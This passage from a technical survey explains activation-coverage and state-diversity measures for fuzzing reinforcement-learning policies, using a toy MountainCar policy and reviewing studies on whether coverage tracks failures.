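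The *DeepGauge* measures also include top-k coverage, where k now means the number of strongest neurons in a layer. For each input x, topₖ(x, i) is the set of the k neurons with the highest outputs in layer i, and the score is the share of all neurons that have been in such a set at least once:

TKNCov(T, k) = |union of topₖ(x, i) over all inputs x and layers i| / |N|

With k = 1, the state (0.9, 0.7) covers h₁, (0, −0.5) covers h₂ and (−0.9, 0.7) covers h₃. A second version counts the distinct combinations of top neurons across the layers. Neither version needs training data or a threshold, but both always select k neurons, even when none is on. In pattern 000 all three outputs are zero, so which neuron counts as strongest depends only on how the code breaks ties.

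### Measures that combine neurons

MC/DC, the aviation standard that requires each condition to affect a decision independently, has a counterpart for networks. Sun, Huang and Kroening (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, treat the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. Their best-known criterion is sign-sign coverage, in which "sign" means on or off. Two inputs x and y cover a pair of neurons, a in one layer and b in the next, if three things hold:

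- a is on for one of the inputs and off for the other;
- b is on for one of the inputs and off for the other;
- every other neuron in a's layer has the same on/off value for both inputs.

The score is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. Two layers of 64 neurons have 4,096 pairs. Three related criteria replace one or both of the on/off changes with a sufficiently large change in value. To keep the number of pairs manageable in large image networks, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applies the criteria to groups of neurons, called feature maps, instead of single neurons.

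*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes these criteria as a way to test how simpler features affect more complex ones, as well as whether each feature appears. But the other neurons' values can change even when their signs do not, so "independently" means less here than it does in software. Suppose the toy policy had another neuron, in a second layer, that turns on when u is above 1. When the state changes from (0.1, −0.2) to (1, −0.9), h₁ and the new neuron turn on, h₂ stays on, and h₃ stays off. The two states therefore cover the pair of h₁ and the new neuron. Yet h₁ rises only from 0 to 0.1, while h₂ rises from 0.3 to 1.9, which would have been enough on its own to turn on the new neuron.

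In TensorFuzz, Odena and Goodfellow did away with on/off values and compared activations by distance. If a(x) is the list of tracked outputs for input x, and A contains the lists stored so far, x is new when

min over a′ in A of ‖a(x) − a′‖ > L

The bars denote ordinary straight-line distance, and the tester chooses L. An approximate nearest-neighbour search keeps the check fast when A is large. This measure works for any type of neuron and any architecture, but it has no natural maximum, so the result is a count of stored lists, not a percentage. The count also depends on the order of the tests. With L = 1 and a single neuron, outputs of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, in that order, result in two stored values, 0 and 1.2. If 0.6 comes first, it is the only one stored, because the other two are within 1 of it.

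Neuron path coverage uses only the neurons that contributed most to a decision. Guo and colleagues describe the procedure, which relies on layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each one contributed. It then divides each neuron's share in the same way, layer by layer, back to the input. In its basic form, the relevance of neuron i is

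Rᵢ = sum over j of (hᵢwᵢⱼ / total input to j) × Rⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Joining the most relevant neurons across the layers gives a critical decision path. The structure-based version of the measure is then

path coverage = critical paths that the tests exercise / critical paths in the reference set

and the reference set comes from the training data. An activation-based version also measures how thoroughly the tests explore the neurons' output values along each path.

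This measure can separate states that have the same activation pattern. In the toy policy, (0.9, 0.7) and (1, 0.9) both have the pattern 111. At (0.9, 0.7) the three neurons contribute 1.6, 0.2 and 1.2 to the braking force, so h₁ matters most. At (1, 0.9) they contribute 1.9, 0.1 and 2.4, so h₃ matters most.

The method can be hard to apply to policies because it groups training examples by class, such as "cat" or "dog". The three actions in MountainCar could serve as classes, but a continuous braking force has none. Guo and colleagues suggest removing the class labels and comparing each test with the whole training distribution, which loses some detail.

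### From a single state to an episode

The tester has to adapt these measures to an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The simplest way is to collect the set of patterns that the policy visits. If α(s) is the activation pattern for state s, this set is

P(e) = {α(s₀), α(s₁), …, α(s_T)}

The fuzzer keeps the test input if P(e) contains a pattern that no earlier episode visited. The other measures extend to episodes in the same way. For example, neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered if any state in the episode activates it.

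Set membership ignores order, which can be recorded through pairs of successive patterns:

E(e) = {(α(sₜ), α(sₜ₊₁)) : 0 ≤ t < T}

Suppose the toy car never goes faster than 0.5, so that h₃ stays off. The other two neurons then divide the states into four groups. In pattern 110 the car is well to the right of centre, and in 000 it is well to the left. In 100 and 010 it is near the centre, moving right and left respectively.

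| Episode | Patterns, without repeats | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 010 → 000 → 100 → 110 | Rolls left, turns round and ends on the right |
| B | 110 → 010 → 000 → 100 | Starts on the right, rolls left, turns round and returns to the centre |

The two episodes visit the same four patterns, so a fuzzer that checks only P(e) would discard B after running A. A fuzzer that records pairs would keep B because B, unlike A, contains the pair 110 → 010, in which the car leaves the right-hand side and heads left.

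Pairs of successive patterns are analogous to AFL's edges, which are pairs of successive blocks of code. Guo and colleagues list no criterion that counts such pairs for feed-forward networks (networks without memory) or for reinforcement learning. The closest method, DeepStellar, is for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. It groups the values of this memory into abstract states and measures how many of the transitions between states seen in training also occur in the tests. The analogy with AFL is reasonable, but counting pairs of patterns has no experimental record comparable to AFL's.

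Guo and colleagues describe other measures that take time into account. Trujillo and colleagues defined neuron coverage for a single step and episode of a reinforcement learning agent, and a cumulative version over many episodes. FalsifyAI, a tool for testing neural controllers, uses two measures with a time window. Instant neuron coverage counts the neurons that are active at least once within the window, and timed neuron coverage counts those that stay active for a set duration. In the toy policy, a car that reaches a speed of 0.6 for one step would cover h₃ under the instant version. Under the timed version, its speed would have to stay above 0.5 for ten steps if that were the set duration.

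Episode length affects all of these scores. A MountainCar episode that times out has 200 steps to reach new patterns, while a successful one may have 110. In a driving simulator, failed episodes tend to be shorter because a crash ends the episode early. If the tester compares episodes by how many patterns they visit, part of the difference will come from their length. Pairs also depend on the simulator's time step, since with a longer step the car can cross a region without any state being recorded there.

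### Recording the activations

A recent fuzzer for image classifiers shows how testers now collect this information. Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, use forward hooks, a feature of the PyTorch library that runs the tester's own function whenever a chosen layer produces its output. The hooks copy the outputs without changing the network's calculations. The fuzzer then does the following for each layer:

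1. It marks a neuron as fired if the absolute value of its output is above a threshold τ, which they set to 0.1. For image layers, it first takes the largest absolute value in each channel.
2. It compares the fired neurons with a stored list of 0s and 1s, one for each neuron, that shows which have fired before.
3. It marks an input as interesting if it fired a neuron that is still 0 in the list.
4. It updates the list with a bitwise OR, so that a 1 never changes back to 0.

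They call this the global union strategy. Their alternative, best-input coverage, stores only the highest share of neurons that any one input has fired, and an input has to beat that record to count as new. In the toy policy, with the same threshold on the ReLU outputs, no input after (0.9, 0.7) would count as new under either strategy, because that state fires every neuron.

The fuzzer runs many inputs through the network at once, which raised its speed on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, from about 15 inputs per second to over 500. Batching slightly changes which inputs are marked as interesting. If ten inputs in a batch activate the same neuron for the first time, Zhang and Sui's algorithm marks all ten, whereas a fuzzer that ran them one by one would mark only the first.

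The same approach works for policies. If the policy has no memory, the tester can save the 200 states from an episode and pass them through the network in one batch afterwards, which gives the same activations as measuring them at every step. A tester can also run many episodes in parallel and record one step of each at a time.

### Choosing layers, thresholds and storage

Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the logits (the network's final scores) or the layer just before them. In a MountainCar policy, tracking the logits records differences in how the policy scores its three actions. Tracking earlier layers records differences in how the network processes the state, including some that later layers cancel out.

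Whether a neuron counts as fired also depends on where the hook sits. Zhang and Sui attach hooks both to layers that compute weighted sums and to ReLU layers. A neuron with a weighted sum of −3 counts as fired before the ReLU, because its absolute value is above 0.1, but not after it, because the ReLU outputs 0. To get activation patterns that match the linear regions, a tester should check whether the weighted sum itself, rather than its absolute value, is above 0. With a threshold of 0.1 on the ReLU output, a neuron at 0.05 counts as off although it still contributes to the result.

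Many policies for continuous control use tanh neurons, whose outputs vary smoothly between −1 and 1, with no off state and no linear regions. A tester can still record whether each output is positive or negative, but states with the same pattern don't share one linear formula. An absolute-value test is worse because it treats −0.8 and 0.8 alike. Dividing the range into intervals is more informative. According to Guo and colleagues, RNN-Test does this for the memory cells of recurrent networks. Three intervals are often a sensible start: below −0.9, from −0.9 to 0.9, and above 0.9. The curve is nearly flat in the two outer intervals, so changes in the neuron's input have little effect on its output.

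Storing patterns is cheap. A pattern of 64 neurons fits in 8 bytes, and for larger networks the tester can store a hash, a short number computed from the pattern. With a 64-bit hash, the chance of any two of ten million different patterns getting the same number is about 3 in a million. A table the size of AFL's bitmap would be too small for this. With 10,000 patterns recorded among its 65,536 entries, a new pattern would have about a 14% chance of landing on an occupied entry, and the fuzzer would wrongly treat it as old. (Zhang and Sui also use hashing, but on the inputs, to keep exact duplicates out of the pool.)

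Comparing hashes shows only whether two patterns are identical. If one neuron out of 1,000 changes, the hash is different. To ignore such small changes, the tester has to store the patterns themselves and count one as new only if it differs from every stored pattern in at least, say, ten neurons. This is TensorFuzz's distance rule applied to on/off values, and it requires a similar search for neighbours.

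### Patterns that no test can reach

To express coverage as a percentage, we need the number of possible activation patterns, which is hard to know. In the toy policy, dividing by all eight combinations would limit the score to 87.5%, because 011 is impossible. For a layer of 64 neurons with two inputs, dividing by 2⁶⁴ would give practically zero regardless of which tests were run.

A linear programming solver can determine which patterns valid inputs could produce. Each pattern corresponds to a list of linear inequalities, and the solver checks whether they have a solution within the permitted input ranges. This is manageable for one small layer, but the number of candidate patterns grows with each layer, so the check soon requires a lot of computation.

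Even a pattern that passes this check may never occur in an episode. If the toy car's engine limits its speed to 0.5, only four of the seven possible patterns can occur, and tests that reach all four would score 57%. Patterns that occur only in states the policy avoids will also stay unvisited, unless the tester starts an episode in such a state. No general method can list the patterns that can still occur under all these restrictions.

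Individual neurons can also be out of reach. *DeepXplore* excluded the fully connected layers of its image networks when measuring the time taken to reach 100% neuron coverage, because some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate. Excluding such layers would not work for a MountainCar policy, whose layers are all fully connected.

These problems affect reporting more than the search. The fuzzer can decide whether to keep a test input by checking whether the episode added a new pattern, which doesn't require a total. For reporting, a count of visited patterns is safer than a percentage, provided that the tester compares it only with counts for the same network and the same neurons. The tester can also report the count as a percentage of the patterns seen in a long random run, though this can exceed 100%.

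### When nothing looks new, and when everything does

A coverage measure can guide the fuzzer only if it counts some inputs, but not all, as new. Suppose the tests have reached (0.9, 0.7) in the toy policy. The next table shows how different measures treat two more states, one far from this point and one almost identical to it.

| Measure | Is (0.6, 0) new? | Is (0.9, 0.71) new? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0 | No | No |
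| Activation pattern | Yes | No |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 4 | Yes | No |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, L = 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Exact activation values | Yes | Yes |

Neuron coverage is saturated. It has reached its maximum, so no later state can count as new, even though six of the seven patterns remain unvisited. This also happens in real networks. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun and colleagues that 25 random images brought a digit classifier close to 100% neuron coverage. With the stricter threshold of 0.75, *DeepXplore* reports that the full set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in its three digit classifiers. On its networks for detecting malicious PDF files, however, the full test set reached 100% even at that threshold.

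Zhang and Sui found the same problem when they compared fuzzers. On a traffic-sign benchmark, all three of their methods reached 100% neuron coverage, but one found 19,229 inputs that broke the specification and another found 75,208. They attribute the difference mainly to the number of inputs each method could process. Once coverage was complete, it could no longer help any method choose which inputs to keep.

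Exact activation values have the opposite fault. In region 110 the toy policy's outputs are p + v and p − v, which together determine p and v, so every new state produces new values. Odena and Goodfellow rejected this option for that reason. A fuzzer that keeps every input is close to random mutation with a growing pool. The other measures can have the same problem if the tester sets them too finely. With k = 1,000 or L = 0.01, the state (0.9, 0.71) would also count as new.

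Depending on the network, there can be too few or too many activation patterns to guide a fuzzer well. A policy with two inputs and one layer of 64 neurons has at most 2,081 patterns, which a fuzzer may exhaust. A policy with camera images as input and thousands of neurons may produce a new pattern in nearly every frame. The excess of new patterns is worse when the fuzzer tests whole episodes, because one new state is enough to make an episode count as new. If each state had an independent 1% chance of showing a new pattern, a 200-step episode would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

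DeepCT, which Guo and colleagues also review, takes an intermediate approach, checking combinations of a few neurons at a time. A layer of 64 neurons has 2,016 pairs with four on/off combinations each, or 8,064 targets. A single state reaches exactly a quarter of them, so the first test cannot saturate this measure. The total also stays the same however many inputs the policy has. In the toy policy, all twelve pair combinations can occur, even though the full pattern 011 cannot.

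A tester can find a suitable setting with a pilot run of a few hundred random episodes, recording how often an episode counts as new. If the rate drops to zero almost immediately, the measure is too coarse, and the tester can track more neurons together, increase k or reduce L. If nearly every episode still counts as new at the end, the tester can track fewer neurons or require a larger difference. The pilot run only shows whether the measure separates episodes. The tester needs a separate test to check whether the episodes it separates are more likely to contain failures.

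## Checking whether activation coverage tracks failures

Activation coverage is useful to a tester only if new activations have something to do with failures. Researchers have looked for that link since 2019, mostly in image classifiers, and have seldom found it. But people make three separate claims about activations, and evidence against one may not count against the others:

- Adequacy: a test set that reaches more activations is more thorough, so a policy that passes it deserves more trust.
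- Guidance: a fuzzer that keeps inputs with new activations finds more failures than the same fuzzer without that rule.
- Detection: the activations in a state reveal whether the policy is heading for trouble.

To check whether coverage measures the adequacy of a test set, a researcher should compare many test sets of the same size on one network, because adding tests tends to raise both coverage and the number of failures. To check whether coverage helps guide a fuzzer toward failures, the researcher should run the same fuzzer with and without the coverage rule. Checking whether activations can be used to detect failures requires states with known outcomes, but no coverage score.

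### The early evidence from image classifiers

*DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as a measure of how comprehensive a test set is, and reported that using it made the generated images more diverse. Neither claim concerns the number of failures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cast doubt on the first claim by reporting that two images, too few for a thorough test, were enough for 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier.

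Coverage measures divide the space of neuron values into a huge number of small cells. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to fool the network) spread throughout these cells, while ordinary images were very sparse. They argued that a tool searching for adversarial examples will therefore find them almost anywhere, so its success may come more from the search for errors than from the coverage it reaches. In their initial experiments with ordinary images, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of its images that the network misclassified.

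The result for ordinary images is more relevant to policies, because a fuzzer that mutates valid starting states does not search for pixel changes that fool the network.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes this result, using a measure of which combinations of input values occur in one data set but not in another. It treats the input values as the network's first layer, which is a stretch because Li and colleagues' criticism concerned the neurons that process those values. The rebuttal supports testing with varied inputs but gives little support for neuron coverage.

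Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger experiment on eight networks. These ranged from a digit classifier with 478 neurons to an image classifier with 563,210, and two of them steer a car from camera images. For each test set, they took 100 images and altered them with one of two standard attack algorithms to cause errors. They added a term to the attack's objective that pushed the activations in a layer towards equal values, so that inactive neurons switched on. They produced 2,095 test sets by varying the attack settings, the target layer and the weight of this term, and recorded how many of the altered images fooled the network.

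Testing each network with two attacks and four activation thresholds gave 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the attack's success. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. The two strong correlations came from the same network under the same attack, and were 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5. A smaller network of the same type gave −0.23 and −0.18 under the same attack and thresholds. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 comparisons.

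Part of this result may come from the method. The attack had to cause errors and spread the activations at the same time, and any second goal is likely to interfere with the first. As the researchers raised the weight of the activation-spreading term from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal to maximise. Harel-Canada and colleagues put it the same way and do not call the measure useless. A coverage-guided fuzzer uses coverage for a more limited purpose, which is to decide which inputs to keep after they have run.

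*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks by the coverage each reached on its original test set. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with a standard estimate of how hard a network is to fool. This suggests that coverage is a poor measure of a network's quality, but it does not show whether coverage can identify the better of two test sets for the same network. The study also found that most coverage measures correlate with one another, so agreement between several of them adds little independent evidence.

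*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer for image networks, with an attack that uses the network's gradients to find which small change to the input would increase the error most. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that the earlier study found DeepHunter less effective, and that retraining on DeepHunter's test cases raised coverage without a matching rise in quality. Someone testing an image classifier could use the gradient attack instead, but this is much harder for a policy because the effect of a changed starting state passes through the simulator at every step, and simulators usually provide no gradients.

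### A direct comparison with and without coverage

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) comes closest to testing the guidance claim. The researchers trained YOLOv3 to draw boxes around people in photographs of crowds, using about 10,000 images, and reserved another 5,000 for finding bugs. They changed images with an adversarial attack or with natural alterations such as brightness, blur and cropping, then compared the network's accuracy on the original and changed versions. A changed image counted as a bug if accuracy fell to 60% or less of its original value (30% in a stricter setting). In some runs, the changed image also had to reach higher coverage than the original. The researchers then added the bugs to the training data and retrained the network.

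| Bugs used for retraining | Test images | Improvement without the coverage rule | Improvement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | Clean | 25.9% | 26.3% |
| Natural alterations | Adversarial | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| Adversarial attack | Clean | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Adversarial | 67.2% | 63.5% |

The percentages are average relative gains in accuracy over the original network. Retraining helped a great deal, but the coverage rule made no clear difference. The small gaps in the table do not show that coverage does harm, because each average without the rule comes from only two retrained networks. The two networks behind the 63.5% in the second row gained 58.3% and 68.6%, a much larger difference than the three-point gap.

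Pavlitskaya and colleagues also used a different rule from a fuzzer's. They compared each changed image only with its own original, so an image could pass without activating anything that earlier tests had missed. And they measured the benefit of retraining, which depends on both the number of bugs and their usefulness as training examples.

### What happened with MountainCar and Super Mario Bros.

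Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues made the first such study of policies in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They trained two Deep Q-Networks on MountainCar for five rounds of 1,000 episodes each, and ran 20 test episodes after each successful training episode.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | States before and after the last action | Current state |
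| Hidden layers | 4, one of which only copies another | 2 |
| Average share of neurons activated in training | 95% | 86% |
| Test episodes | 37,260 | 74,240 |
| Test episodes in which the car reached the flag | 42% | 77% |
| Correlation between neuron coverage and reward | −0.06 | −0.56 |

Model A activated more of its neurons in training but did worse in testing. The researchers conclude that good neuron coverage does not necessarily mean success at the task. He et al. cite this as one reason to doubt that neuron coverage is useful for testing policies.

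A negative correlation between coverage and reward could be useful to a tester, because a fuzzer looks for episodes that go badly. In Model B, episodes with higher coverage tended to earn less reward. The correlation was −0.56, so a linear fit accounts for about 31% of the variation in reward, compared with less than 1% in Model A. If the Model B relationship held for a finished policy, higher coverage would be a sign of likely failure.

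There are also good reasons not to rely on the result for Model B. Trujillo and colleagues appear to have calculated the correlations over training, when the network's weights changed from episode to episode and some of its actions were random. They suggest that the correlation is negative because of exploration, since a car that tries many actions activates more neurons and wastes time. This source of variation disappears in a finished policy that always takes its best-scoring action. The study also did no fuzzing and did not compare test sets. It tested whether coverage indicates a good policy, which is not one of the three claims.

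In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024), Tappler and Lorber tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Super Mario Bros. They used model learning to build a Markov decision process, a simplified model of the game with a probability for each transition, and compared several ways of selecting test cases from it. For each test set, they measured the failures it found and the neurons it activated. The more sophisticated selection methods found more failures, but finding more failures was not associated with high neuron coverage.

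Tappler and Lorber's result is evidence against the adequacy claim for policies, because someone who ranked the test sets by neuron coverage could have preferred a worse one. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to guide a fuzzer. A test set can find many failures by repeatedly reaching one dangerous part of a level, where the same neurons are active each time. The result therefore shows that high coverage is unnecessary for finding failures, but a fuzzer might still find more with a coverage rule than without one. The evidence also comes from one agent in one game.

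### Crashes with unusual activations

Pang and colleagues report a finding that seems to suggest the opposite. Their fuzzer, MDPFuzz, does not use activations to decide which inputs to keep, but they recorded the activations afterwards for five kinds of model: two driving policies in CARLA, networks that steer an aircraft away from others, a team of agents that must reach landmarks without colliding, and the BipedalWalker robot. They plotted the activations with t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a plane and tries to keep similar lists close together. In all five cases, the activations from crashing runs were clearly separated from those in normal runs. Activations from runs with randomly mutated starts were mostly mixed in with the normal ones.

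Pang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that crashes trigger abnormal logic inside the networks. A simpler possible explanation is that the activations differ only because the policy was in a different situation. For example, a car about to hit a fence has a fence in front of it, which is not true for most of a normal drive.

The search method may also have contributed. MDPFuzz favours starts that lead to low rewards or unfamiliar sequences of states, so the crashes it finds are likely to be unusual in ways unrelated to crashing. The randomly mutated runs do not control for this, because they were not selected for being unusual. A better control would be runs that MDPFuzz kept because they were unfamiliar but that ended safely. If their activations looked like those of the crashes, the plot would show the effect of the fuzzer's selection rather than a pattern specific to failure.

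Whatever the cause, a detector can use the difference. Pang and colleagues built one from 6,000 recorded activations, half of them abnormal, and set aside 20% for testing. Mean-Shift clustering found the centres of the normal and abnormal groups, and the detector raised an alarm when a new state's activations were too far from the normal ones. The area under the ROC curve, a standard score for such detectors, was above 0.78 for every model. A score of 0.78 means that the detector will rate a randomly chosen abnormal state as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

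Abnormal states would be much rarer in use than in this data set. If one state in 1,000 is abnormal, and a detector catches 70% of abnormal states but also flags 5% of normal ones, only about one alarm in 70 would be real. Splitting the data at random may also have inflated the score. Successive states in an episode are similar, so the detector may have been tested on states almost identical to some in its training data. A stricter test would hold out whole episodes, or whole types of crash.

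*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker) combines activation analysis with model checking, which determines whether a policy can behave unsafely. Labels from model checking would not depend on which crashes a fuzzer happened to find. But model checking needs a formal model of the environment, which CARLA lacks.

### Why a detector can work when coverage does not

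A detector has to recognise a particular region of activations, whereas coverage increases whenever tests reach a new region, dangerous or not. Suppose a policy can produce 1,000 activation patterns, of which normal episodes reach 400, and it crashes in ten of the remaining 600. A detector that has learned to recognise those ten can raise an alarm whenever one appears. A fuzzer guided by coverage gives equal weight to all 600, so it could find the 590 harmless patterns and raise coverage from 40% to 99% without a single crash.

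The coverage rule still has some value in this example, because the old patterns contain no crashes and a fuzzer that never left them would find nothing. Pang and colleagues' finding supports the guidance claim to this extent, provided that crashes do lie outside the normal region. How much the rule helps depends on what proportion of the new patterns are harmless, and their plots give no estimate of that.

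The example also assumes that a crash requires an unusual activation pattern. A policy may fail through a series of ordinary decisions, each made slightly too late, without producing a new activation pattern. A detector that looks at one state at a time would also miss such a failure.

Pang and colleagues did not use neuron coverage to guide their fuzzer, partly because existing measures evaluate single inputs, while an episode is a sequence of any length whose states depend on one another. They therefore did not compare their fuzzer with one guided by activations, and the detector's score cannot replace that comparison.

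### Finer measures and what they leave unsolved

The usual reply to the negative studies is that they mostly tested crude measures. The failure of plain neuron coverage does not rule out a better measure. One attempt is neuron path coverage, which follows the neurons that contribute most to a decision. The experiments planned in *NPC* (2022) would check whether a test set with one-sided behaviour gets a low score, as it should. Many earlier studies lacked this useful check.

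Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops thresholds altogether. It measures how widely the outputs in a layer spread and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons the score is

NLC = (1/m²) × sum over all i and j of |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons i and j, and cov(i, i) is the variance of one neuron. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues' experiments found that NLC did better than earlier measures.

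Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with 5 and −5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. In the opposite order, only 10 and −10 count and the score stays at 100. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

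These defects are most serious for measuring adequacy, where a tester needs to compare scores from different test sets. A fuzzer can use a measure that depends on order, as TensorFuzz does. But as the example shows, a rule based on variance favours extreme outputs and discards new behaviour in the middle of the range, which is a problem for guiding a fuzzer too. For a driving policy, it might keep an episode with very hard braking and reject one with an unfamiliar mixture of moderate braking and steering.

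Kim and colleagues also question the evidence in NLC's favour. Yuan and colleagues ranked test sets by their presumed diversity and credited coverage measures that reproduced the ranking. This method assumes that coverage and diversity are the same thing, and it does not show that the higher-ranked sets find more failures.

The negative studies have a similar weakness in what they count. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls comparisons based on the number of wrong predictions highly misleading, because many of them usually have the same cause. The paper instead groups similar wrong predictions and treats each group as one fault. A test set with high coverage might contain fewer wrong predictions than another but reveal more distinct faults, which counting wrong predictions would not show.

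Even a better coverage measure would not fully establish that a test set is adequate, because coverage measured inside a network gives little information about what the network has failed to learn. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the tests share the biases of the training data. If a driving policy's training data contained no cyclists, the policy may have no neurons that respond specifically to them. Tests could then activate every neuron without including a cyclist.

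Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2025, say that coverage is used both to judge test sets and to steer the search, and they list its correlation with testing objectives as an unsolved problem. They also call for standard benchmarks, because studies differ so much in their data, networks and evaluation methods. These differences would help explain how Yuan and colleagues could report strong results for a measure whose relation to failures remains disputed.

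### Transformer-based policies

No study published by early October 2026 appears to have checked activation coverage against failures in a transformer-based policy. Transformers, the networks used in large language models, process a sequence of items and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. The older results may not carry over to transformers, because a transformer policy may take a history of observations as input. A single step then produces a separate set of activations for each item in the history, and the tester has to decide which ones to record. Many transformers also use smooth neurons, which have no sharp boundary between on and off. According to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, the neural-network version of MC/DC, an existing coverage measure, assumes a fully connected feed-forward network and does not extend to networks with attention.

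## Measuring how varied the situations in the tests are

State diversity depends only on the states that occur in an episode. A tester can therefore measure it the same way for a small MountainCar network, a transformer, or a policy whose activations the tester can't see. The hard part is deciding how different two states or two episodes must be to count as different situations.

### Dividing the state space into cells

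The simplest measure is state coverage. The tester divides the range of each variable into k bins, which turns the state space into a grid. For a state s, the bin number of variable i is

binᵢ(s) = k × (sᵢ − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value), rounded down

and a variable at its highest value goes into the last bin. The bin numbers of all d variables together identify one cell of the grid. Then

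state coverage = different cells reached / kᵈ

In MountainCar, ten bins per variable make each cell 0.18 wide in position and 0.014 wide in velocity. A car at rest at −0.5 is in position bin 3 and velocity bin 5, counting from 0. One push to the right moves it so little that it stays in the same cell, so coverage does not rise. The borders between cells are arbitrary, so starting positions of −0.481 and −0.479 fall in different bins even though −0.59 and −0.49 share one.

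He and colleagues used this measure, with 5, 10 and 100 bins, to evaluate their fuzzer CureFuzz. The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of variables:

| Variables | Cells with 5 bins | Cells with 10 bins | Cells with 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10² | 10⁴ |
| 4 | 625 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| 15 | about 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

No fuzzer can fill the larger grids. In 12 hours on BipedalWalker, Pang and colleagues ran about 6,600 mutated inputs with 300 states each, or about 2 million states. A grid over just 15 of the robot's 24 state variables, with ten bins each, has 10^15 cells, so 2 million states could cover at most 0.0000002% of them.

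The scores reported by He and colleagues show the same effect. In Coop Navi, where a team of agents must reach landmarks without colliding, CureFuzz covered 0.059% of the cells when the grid used 5 bins and a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁸ when it used 100. These figures don't show how thorough the tests were and are useful only for comparing two sets of tests on the same grid.

For BipedalWalker, He and colleagues report the share of ground types that the tests included, rather than using bins. The robot meets only four types (flat ground, pits, steps and stumps), so this share could not be as low as the 0.42% they give for CureFuzz. They probably measured the share of sequences of ground types.

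Compressing the states first can keep the grid small. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) projects them onto fewer dimensions, which makes coverage practical to compute. However, a projection usually keeps the directions in which the recorded states vary most. If pedestrians appear in very few recorded drives, the distance to the nearest pedestrian may hardly affect the projection, so a near miss could land in the same cell as an empty road.

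### Counting small combinations and new states

A tester can also keep all the variables but check only a few at a time. Steinmetz and colleagues do this for planning puzzles, where each variable has a limited list of values. The novelty of a state s is the size of the smallest combination of values that s contains and no state in the pool contains. Suppose the pool for a driving policy has three entries:

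- dry road, daylight, heavy traffic
- wet road, darkness, heavy traffic
- wet road, daylight, light traffic

A state with an icy road has novelty 1, because the value "icy" is new. A dry road in darkness has novelty 2, whatever the traffic, because the two values have each occurred, but never together. A wet road in daylight with heavy traffic has novelty 3, because the pool contains every pair of these values but not all three at once. A lower number means a more unusual state.

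Steinmetz and colleagues keep only states with a novelty of 1 or 2. Requiring a new value of a single variable was too strict in many of their puzzles, and checking combinations of three or more took too long. With 15 variables of ten values each, there are 105 pairs of variables and 10,500 pairs of values, compared with 10¹⁵ complete states. But the filter would reject the wet road in daylight with heavy traffic, even if the policy crashed only when all three conditions occurred together.

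In Transport, a delivery puzzle, the filter made the bugs more varied without making them more frequent. The share of test states from which the policy avoidably failed to reach the goal fell slightly, from 56.2% to 50.9%. Among those bugs, the share with a pair of values that no other bug had rose from 37.0% to 58.4%. The average number of separate regions of connected bug states rose from 1.1 to 5.7.

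If the states are discrete, a tester can simply count the new ones. The genetic search in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* evolves sequences of actions for Super Mario Bros., which later bring the policy into varied situations. Each sequence receives a fitness score:

fitness = 2 × coverage + 1.5 × positive reward + 1 × (1 − size of negative reward)

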